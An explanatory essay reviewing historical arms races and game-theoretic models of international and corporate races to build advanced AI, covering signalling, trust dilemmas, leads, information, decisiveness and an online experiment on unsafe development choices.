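The naval race between Britain and Germany shows how hard it can be to choose between the models. Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Britain depended on imports and had only a small army, so it saw the fleet as a threat to its survival. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told Edward VII that a superior German navy would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin.

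Jervis calls the British view of the German navy half correct. The navy was a weapon against Britain, but Germany also had colonies and overseas trade that the British fleet could seize or blockade in any quarrel. British leaders often overlooked how threatening their own precautions looked to Germany.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete. Britain had many more of those older ships than Germany, so the new design gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. The following year, amid a public panic, the British government planned four ships, with four more if needed, and then ordered all eight. Talks in 1912 failed, largely because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. By then Germany was moving money to its army, and Britain kept the larger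 fleet.

Supporters of the deterrence model can say that firmness worked, because Britain outbuilt Germany and Germany gave up trying to match it. But the race also damaged relations and helped push Britain towards France and Russia, which left Germany feeling surrounded. Both accounts can be true because they concern different results of the policy.

In August 1914, the pressure to move first came from the armies, whose commanders thought that a quick advance would decide the war. Both navies prepared to defend themselves, because submarines, mines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in harbour. The naval race was the most conspicuous one, but it did not directly start the First World War and was less dangerous than the race between the armies. A public contest over AI models could likewise be less dangerous than a less visible one.

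### How can a state prove that it wants only security?

If Britain and Germany had both wanted only security, they would have needed a way to prove it. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who described the dilemma at about the same time as Herz, saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their suspicion, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008).

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is more hopeful. Promises are easy to make, so an aggressor can make them too. An act that carries risk is more convincing if a trustworthy state is more willing than an untrustworthy one to take that risk for cooperation.

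Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a simple version of Kydd's model. Two states choose twice whether to cooperate or compete. A benign state gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if it competes while the other cooperates. A hostile state gets 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if it competes while the other cooperates. Either type gets 0 if both states compete and loses 1 if it cooperates while the other competes. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's.

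A state's first move reveals what it wants only if the stakes of the first round are neither too small nor too large compared with those of the second. If they are very small, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust and then cheat when more is at stake. If they are very large, even a benign state will be afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes, benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not.

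The payoffs make it possible to calculate this middle range. If each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, the first round must be worth between two-thirds of the second round's value and twice that value. If each puts the chance at only one in ten, the range is 0.2 to 0.25 times the second round's value. Distrustful rivals can still reassure each other in theory, but they must make the first round smaller and judge its size much more exactly.

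Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. As Kydd predicted, benign pairs cooperated most often when the first round had middling stakes, but they cooperated much less often than he expected. When trust was low, 60 to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at middling stakes. Students playing for small sums are poor stand-ins for national leaders, but the test conditions were unusually favorable to the theory because everyone knew the rules and the exact odds that the other player was hostile.

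Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can safely reveal their motives only when attack and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. With AI, attack and defence are not distinguishable, and one may also have the advantage.

It is also hard to find an AI signal of the right size. Telling a rival about a new model shortly before release gives away little, so a hostile government could do it too. Stopping all frontier training might convince the rival, but a frightened government would not dare to do it. Letting foreign inspectors check how one large data centre uses its chips might fall between the two, because the inspectors could learn something valuable but the whole national effort would not be at risk.

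### Would a faster race be safer?

Reassurance takes time, and AI researchers disagree about whether more time would help. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close a rival is to building it or what that rival intends. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This period would be shorter if AGI came sooner and governments could watch each other's progress. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

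Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and companies could see test results, computing power used and other signs of progress, even if code and training data stayed secret. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of confusion to shorten.

Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He sees speed as the danger. Companies used to hold some finished models for many months before releasing them, but outside testing now often takes days or weeks. Governments would rush military systems in the same way. Automated forces might then start a "flash war", in which machines respond to each other faster than people can intervene. He also fears that a government would attack because it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear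 weapons.

If Brundage is right about when AGI will arrive, Kreps's proposal would save very little time and give up testing when it was most needed. The jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in April 2026 fits his expectation of sudden change better than hers of slow progress, though one jump is not enough to establish when AGI will arrive.

Cold War history supports openness more than speed. American fears of a "missile gap" faded after spy satellites showed in the early 1960s that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles. Building missiles faster would not have revealed this. A hurried race may even make openness less likely by giving companies and governments more reason to guard their secrets.

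Clear information can also be frightening. A government that sees its rival far behind may relax, but one that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may feel it has to act. Kreps is right that ambiguity causes mistakes, but removing it helps most when the truth is reassuring, and a faster race doesn't guarantee that it will be.

### Have arms races led to war?

Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. His definition of an arms race sets the threshold at 10% growth a year. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with only three of the other 71 (4%).

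Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of countries in the world wars separately, so a few huge wars could produce much of his result. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined these pairs and used a simpler measure of a build-up, which required both states to have raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them.

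Later studies again found a link between arms races and war, though a weaker one than Wallace's. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample compared the competing measures and concluded that mutual build-ups made war more likely. In later work, she found this pattern before the Second World War but not after it. Nuclear weapons may explain the change, since they made war between the strongest states far more destructive.

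All these studies start with disputes, so they miss arms races that never led to one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to avoid this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by starting with a list of rival states and looking for arms races between them. Rivals that raced were more likely to have disputes and wars than rivals that did not.

Even this comparison cannot prove that the weapons caused the wars. The most hostile rivals are probably the most likely both to arm and to fight, so an arms race may be a result of their hostility as well as a cause. Many arms races have also ended without war. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, use such cases to study how states can slow a race through their own restraint, unspoken bargaining or formal talks.

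The statistics are only a rough guide to AI, because they measure military budgets. But the problem of rivalry applies directly, since the United States and China were divided over Taiwan before either had a frontier model. A slower AI race could remove one reason for war between them, but it would not settle that dispute.

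## When does racing pay, and when does holding back pay?

Richardson's equations describe governments that do not think ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a government that does think ahead would still race. In recent models of AI races, a larger shared danger makes restraint easier to sustain, but the models differ on whether danger alone can end a race that has already begun.

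### Two countries and one prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which two countries each choose once between baseline and accelerated development, without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating means speeding up development by putting less effort into reducing risk.

One country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other can adopt the technology later and receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added danger of misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

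Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. A country can then expect these payoffs on average:

| Its own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 4 |

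Accelerating against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Winning instead of losing is worth A − B. Breaking mutual restraint therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With these numbers the left side is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 6.6 instead of 6. It also does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet.

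If c is 2, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5.6, so neither country wants to accelerate if it trusts the other to hold back. This is Rousseau's stag hunt again, also known as a trust dilemma. A country loses 1.6 by holding back when its rival accelerates, and 0.4 by accelerating when its rival holds back. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same. That threshold is 1.6 divided by c, so it drops to 20% if c is 8.

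Yet however large c becomes, mutual acceleration remains a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country gains by changing only its own choice. A country that slows down while its rival accelerates still has all of c subtracted from its payoff and has a worse chance of winning. When c is 2, its payoff is 2.4 instead of the 4 it would get by accelerating.

This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country causes all the danger and a second adds none. If the second added more than 1.6 to the danger, a country would do better to slow down even if the other did not. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could relax.

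### What changes when countries can choose again?

Governments can change their speed over time. In a repeated version of the model, each round ends without AGI with probability p, in which case the countries earn returns from ordinary AI and then choose again. Each country earns C if both hold back, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone.

If each country has to keep the same speed until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

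C − F > [(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a long wait for AGI makes cooperation easier, because the returns during the wait then matter more. This holds only if those returns are higher for holding back. If faster development brings better products and more customers, F is larger than C, and a long wait strengthens the temptation to accelerate.

Cooperation is more likely if countries can react to each other. Under a strategy called the grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If all the interim returns are equal, both keep holding back when c is greater than (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With c at 1, p only has to exceed 0.375. The same numbers gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose once. With repeated choices, a country that accelerates first has an advantage for just one round, after which its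 rival is racing too and the danger remains.

A round is the time a country takes to notice cheating and respond. The shorter that time, the less likely AGI is to arrive before the response, and the less there is to gain by cheating.

Repeated play doesn't always make cooperation easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would give them the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant choice. In this model, repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

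### Does a bigger prize make racing wiser?

In the RAND model, a country has more reason to race as A − B grows. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger grows with the prize. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care above all about survival.

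A rival that also believed the system could defeat any army would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might go to war to stop it. If the developer lost control, the system could defeat the developer's army too. If the developer kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would race only if it expected its rival to.

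The RAND formula can express this argument. Suppose that the expected cost, c, is always some fraction k of the prize, A − B. The prize then cancels out of the test, so its size doesn't affect the choice. If the other state holds back, accelerating is better only if k is less than 0.5 − x. With x at 0.3, holding back too is better once the expected cost exceeds a fifth of the prize.

States also need less trust in each other to hold back when a race would be worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives a standard stag hunt with payoffs of 3 for cooperating together, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for defecting together and 0 for cooperating alone. A player should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman raise the payoff for cooperating together to 10, which lowers the threshold to about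 11%. (Their printed table appears to swap the payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone, so these figures follow their text.) They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

But c depends on how likely a disaster is as well as how bad it would be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If those leaders think Chinese dominance and losing control are equally bad, they will build it. They would hold back if an agreement could cut the 20% to below 10%. Someone can accept the whole argument about how terrible failure would be and still favour racing, because they think failure is unlikely or China is hard to restrain.

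Rendall and colleagues also warn of three risks of racing, but their list is different: a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. They fear that weaker states in the race would hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions.

Unlike the other two dangers, being overtaken is one country's loss and the other's gain. It therefore belongs in A − B rather than c, and can look like a reason to go faster. Rendall and colleagues argue against going faster, because they think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If c is 1, the United States gets 6.6 by sprinting while China holds back, but only 5 once China responds, which is less than the 6 it would have kept by not sprinting. Their advice assumes that China's choice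 depends on America's. If China will sprint whatever the United States does, the United States loses nothing by provoking it.

### Can danger end a race that has already begun?

In the RAND model, no harm is large enough to make a country slow down alone, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a large enough harm rules out racing altogether. The paper models two states that each choose whether to pause or race. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The paper takes the 15% figure from surveys of experts.

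A state gets 1 for a safe victory and 1 − W for a safe defeat, so W measures the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C. The parameter σ measures how uncertain the contest is. When σ is small, a slight edge nearly guarantees victory.

For evenly matched states, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/2 − 1

and the better reply to a rival that races if

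C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/2 − 1

Some examples show how much these thresholds can vary.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma. Uncertainty favours restraint because it makes a sprint less likely to decide the contest. A smaller advantage for the winner also favours restraint. If one state has a large lead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races.

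The low thresholds depend on C, which reflects how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. If the winner takes everything, a C of zero means that the two are equally bad. A government that held this view, like the American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example, would race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. With σ at 0.1, the same formula gives a trust dilemma only once that risk reaches about 50%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether leaders think human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival.

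Racing can disappear in this model because catastrophe depends only on how careful the winner was. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state that pauses against an equally capable racer still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, everyone is safe. We would not expect a state that had stopped development to win, so the model's "pause" is closer to careful development than to a real halt. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, its pause would prevent nothing, and racing would again be the best reply to a racer, however bad a catastrophe would be.

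The paper also claims that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Its evidence includes open letters from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and President Biden's order on safety reporting. Trump later rescinded that order, so growing concern among experts does not reliably change what a government does.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find another way for danger to end a race. They model two companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. At any time, each company can choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both companies' profits. Pacing means letting AI advance only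 as fast as safety knowledge does.

Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disasters would strike during a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting mutual pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
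- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, because a company that paces itself then gives up less growth. If g rises to 0.9, the dividing lines fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Racing can end here because the leader alone determines how far AI is ahead of safety. If it slows to the speed of safety research, the danger stops until its rival catches up. In the middle range, slowing still isn't worthwhile against a rival that never slows. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows this much until its rival catches up gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, while one that races immediately gets 0.345.

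The key difference between these models is therefore whether one competitor can reduce the shared danger by holding back. In the RAND model, it cannot. In the moratorium model, it can if it wins, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can while it leads. For the United States, the answer depends on how close China is. If the best Chinese AI models are four to eight months behind, an American pause might remove the danger at the frontier for about that long.

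### How soon would a rival notice?

The leader might also hide its progress by using its best models only internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it. A company that cheats can build a lead during this delay, before its rival responds.

Transparency matters most when the danger is moderate. Take the same α, β and g as before, the discount rate of 3 from the paper's examples, and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety. If the hazard is 0.9, pacing survives only if cheating is noticed within about 0.6 units of time. If it is 0.6, the delay must be shorter than 0.09. If it is above 1, pacing survives any delay, because cheating is too dangerous even if nobody notices.

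*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which stopping is permanent. The danger comes from developing AI, not from using it, so it ends when both companies stop. If each can immediately see the other stop, there is a limit to how far they will go, because a company at that limit knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may go on forever, in which case disaster is certain.

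The outcome also depends on trust, since a company may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the companies may either stop at once or race until disaster. At high levels, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can backfire at those intermediate levels. If each company can quickly find out whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore keep both from stopping immediately when they otherwise would have, although a large enough improvement restores that outcome. This suggests that two governments should agree to stop at the same time, because if each only promises to stop after the other, both will wait.

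### Do real governments fit the models?

The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same prize and the same danger. If they disagree about the danger, one country that doubts it is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States puts c at 1 and China puts it at 2. The United States will accelerate whatever China does. China would hold back if it could trust the United States to do the same, but it knows that it can't, so it accelerates too.

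Doubt about what the other side believes can be enough to make a state race. China needs to be more than 80% sure that the United States will hold back before it is better off holding back too, and remarks like Hegseth's, that slowness is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, make American restraint harder to believe. Shared research on the dangers of AI could help, but each government would also need to know that the other accepted the results.

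Treating each country as a single decision-maker is a larger simplification. A president facing an election in two years may care more about a lead now than a disaster later. Companies also have their own reasons to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers that compete for a commercial prize and each bear only part of the danger their own speed creates. In the paper's main example, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on the computing power they use for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%.

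The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not predictions. His comparison of what causes the extra risk from racing is more useful. On average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of that risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%. When one company slows down alone, the others only partly slow down.

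In September 2026, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, and in his model it does not slow the race. It would give a foreign government little proof of American restraint.

The models also assume that the race ends. In the RAND model, it ends when one country reaches AGI, and both then collect their payoffs. But followers can copy much of what leaders do, which raises B. If B were 6 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and even with c at 1 the countries would face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Distillation and stolen secrets frustrate the American companies that pay for research, but they may also weaken the case for accelerating by making second place less bad.

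A race is harder to make safe if it continues after someone wins. In the moratorium model, whether there is a catastrophe depends only on how careful the first state to build superintelligence is. The paper acknowledges that the loser might go on to build its own system. If it did so carelessly, the winner's caution would only have delayed the danger.

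## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

A larger lead may not always make a race safer. A state that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down can stop the danger until its rival catches up. One well-known model supports the view that a race becomes more dangerous as the lead shrinks, but later work suggests that a rival just behind the leader can be more dangerous than one that has drawn level.

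### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

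A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's victory. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by ∆. The runner-up can still win if it chooses a level of safety more than ∆ below the leader's. It would then get slightly less than s − ∆, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as es is no larger than ∆, so the most safety the leader can afford is

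s = ∆/e

or complete safety if ∆ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and can't get more by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety also halves, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Doubling enmity would have the same effect. If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would take fewer and win.

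The runner-up never actually takes the gamble in this model. The leader cuts corners because the runner-up could.

The model measures a lead by how much safety a rival would have to give up to overcome it. If dropping every precaution would save a developer 12 months, a six-month lead would count as 0.5, and with enmity at 1 the leader's safety would also be 0.5. If doing so would save only three months, the same lead would allow complete safety. Nobody knows the figure for frontier AI, so an American lead of four to eight months can't be converted into a level of safety. The example does show why Armstrong and colleagues favour research into kinds of AI that developers can't build much faster by taking risks.

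### More rivals and more information

The leader's safety also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so skimping on safety gains a team little. The table shows the chance of disaster in a few cases, calculated from their formulas.

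| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If capabilities are public, the runner-up in a crowded race is likely to be closer to the leader. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by making its own AI unsafe. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

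In a more recent model, too, splitting up an industry can be dangerous. According to Gan, the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that when more developers share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could also increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about its own capability has to choose a level of safety that suits an average team. If it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to take more risks. If every team's capability is public, a strong team may also learn that another is close behind and cut precautions it would otherwise have kept.

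When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless team can win only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. A single close rival is still enough to make the leader reckless if everything is public. However, public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and µ is small, as in the last row of the table.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The conclusions probably differ because competitors can do different things with what they learn about each other. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how hard to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep changing their speed, so a company that sees its rival break an understanding can respond. Publishing capability test results may therefore be more useful to governments that have an agreement to enforce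 than to governments that are simply racing.

### What if luck can decide the race?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Two states again trade safety for performance, but the state that performs worse can still get lucky. If their performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

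exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when researchers already know what to do, for instance because they are improving an existing technology, and less decisive when they have to search through many ideas to find one that works. By this reasoning, AI development would become more dangerous if it became a matter of scaling up a known method.

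Whether information makes a race safer also depends on how decisive the race is. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect outweighs the second, so public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore applies most strongly to races that leave little to chance.

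Ignorance about a rival can also do harm. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. The more those precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race is. Each state benefits from the other's precautions, so each is tempted to leave precautions to its rival.

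### When does a laggard gamble?

In these models, a state must choose how much risk to take before it knows whether it will win. A real government can also wait until it understands a technology better. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this option and compares it with President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This would have allowed a faster response, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

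In the model, two states learn about a technology at random speeds and pass through three levels of knowledge. A state at the third level can use the technology without risk and is sure to win unless its rival also reaches that level. Before that, it can wait or deploy what it has. A state at the second level can choose between its most capable version and a weaker one that it understands better. A state at the first level has only one version, which it understands poorly.

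A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. As before, e is enmity, and it is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

A simplified case shows why a laggard might still gamble. Suppose that it is certain to lose if it waits, but it can deploy its technology once before the leader wins. It then has a 10% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and an 80% chance of achieving nothing and losing anyway. The gamble is better than waiting if

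−0.1 − 0.8e > −e

which is true when e is above 0.5. At an enmity of 0.7, the laggard expects to lose 0.66 by gambling and 0.70 by waiting. At 0.3, it expects to lose 0.34 by gambling and only 0.30 by waiting, so it waits.

The laggard's choice therefore depends on two things. It must hate the prospect of losing, and its inferior technology must have a reasonable chance of settling the contest. In the full model, Stafford and colleagues multiply enmity by the chance that such an attempt ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. For a range of conditions, the result determines whether a close race is safer:

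- If the product is high, the laggard gambles, and the race becomes safer if it catches up.
- If the product is moderate, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.
- If the product is very low, both states wait until they have mastered the technology.

Catching up can make a desperate laggard more careful. Because it now understands the technology better, it can deploy a system as powerful as its old one with a much smaller risk of disaster. A laggard that was content to wait may instead become less careful and deploy once it has a reasonably safe version, and the leader may deploy too.

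A laggard that is very far behind is usually harmless because its technology has little chance of winning. It becomes more dangerous once it has improved enough for a gamble to be worthwhile, and may become less dangerous again if it catches up. A laggard can also make the leader more reckless, because a leader that fears the laggard will cause a disaster may deploy early to end the race before that happens.

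Safety research can make a disaster more likely in this model. In one example with enmity at 0.3, a laggard may wait if its most capable version has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. Below that level, both states always deploy the most capable version they have, so cutting the risk from 18% to 16% could raise the overall chance of a disaster. Large enough improvements do lower the overall chance, and even modest ones are more likely to do so when enmity is high, because the states are then already taking the risk.

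### Does it matter how near the finish is?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race among 100 developers that repeatedly compete in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Strategies spread through the population as developers copy what has worked for others.

An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out its gains. When the finish is near, the final prize matters much more than the profits along the way. If everyone switches from safe to unsafe development, each developer still has the same share of the prize. They all get it s times sooner, but each loses it with probability p. On average, they are better off with safe development if

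p > 1 − 1/s

But individual developers have a further reason to be unsafe, since an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Safe strategies therefore do better than unsafe ones only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, these two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Developers take risks below 33% and are better off for it, while above 78% they choose safety without being forced to. Regulation helps between the two, where everyone would do better with precautions but unsafe development spreads anyway. This middle range widens when there are more than two competitors.

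When the finish is far away, profits along the way matter more than the prize, and safe strategies usually win. Han and colleagues find conditions under which a regulator should encourage developers to take more risks.

The paper's advice is hard to apply to catastrophic risks because it defines social welfare as the average gain to the developers. The paper also considers setbacks that hurt rival developers, but a disaster could harm many people outside the race. Faster progress may justify a 30% chance that a company loses its investment, but not a 30% chance of a global catastrophe. The contrast between near and distant finishes is more useful. A government that believes AGI is two years away has more reason to fear a rival's shortcut than one that expects to spend decades selling ordinary AI products.

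### How do people behave when they fall behind?

None of these models shows that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on people recruited online. Each participant played a company competing against one other.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in each round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2, and tied players shared it.

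A winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could lose everything earned in the race, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

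Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured with a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% version after seeing that people behaved differently from their original model, and players in that version took significantly more risks.

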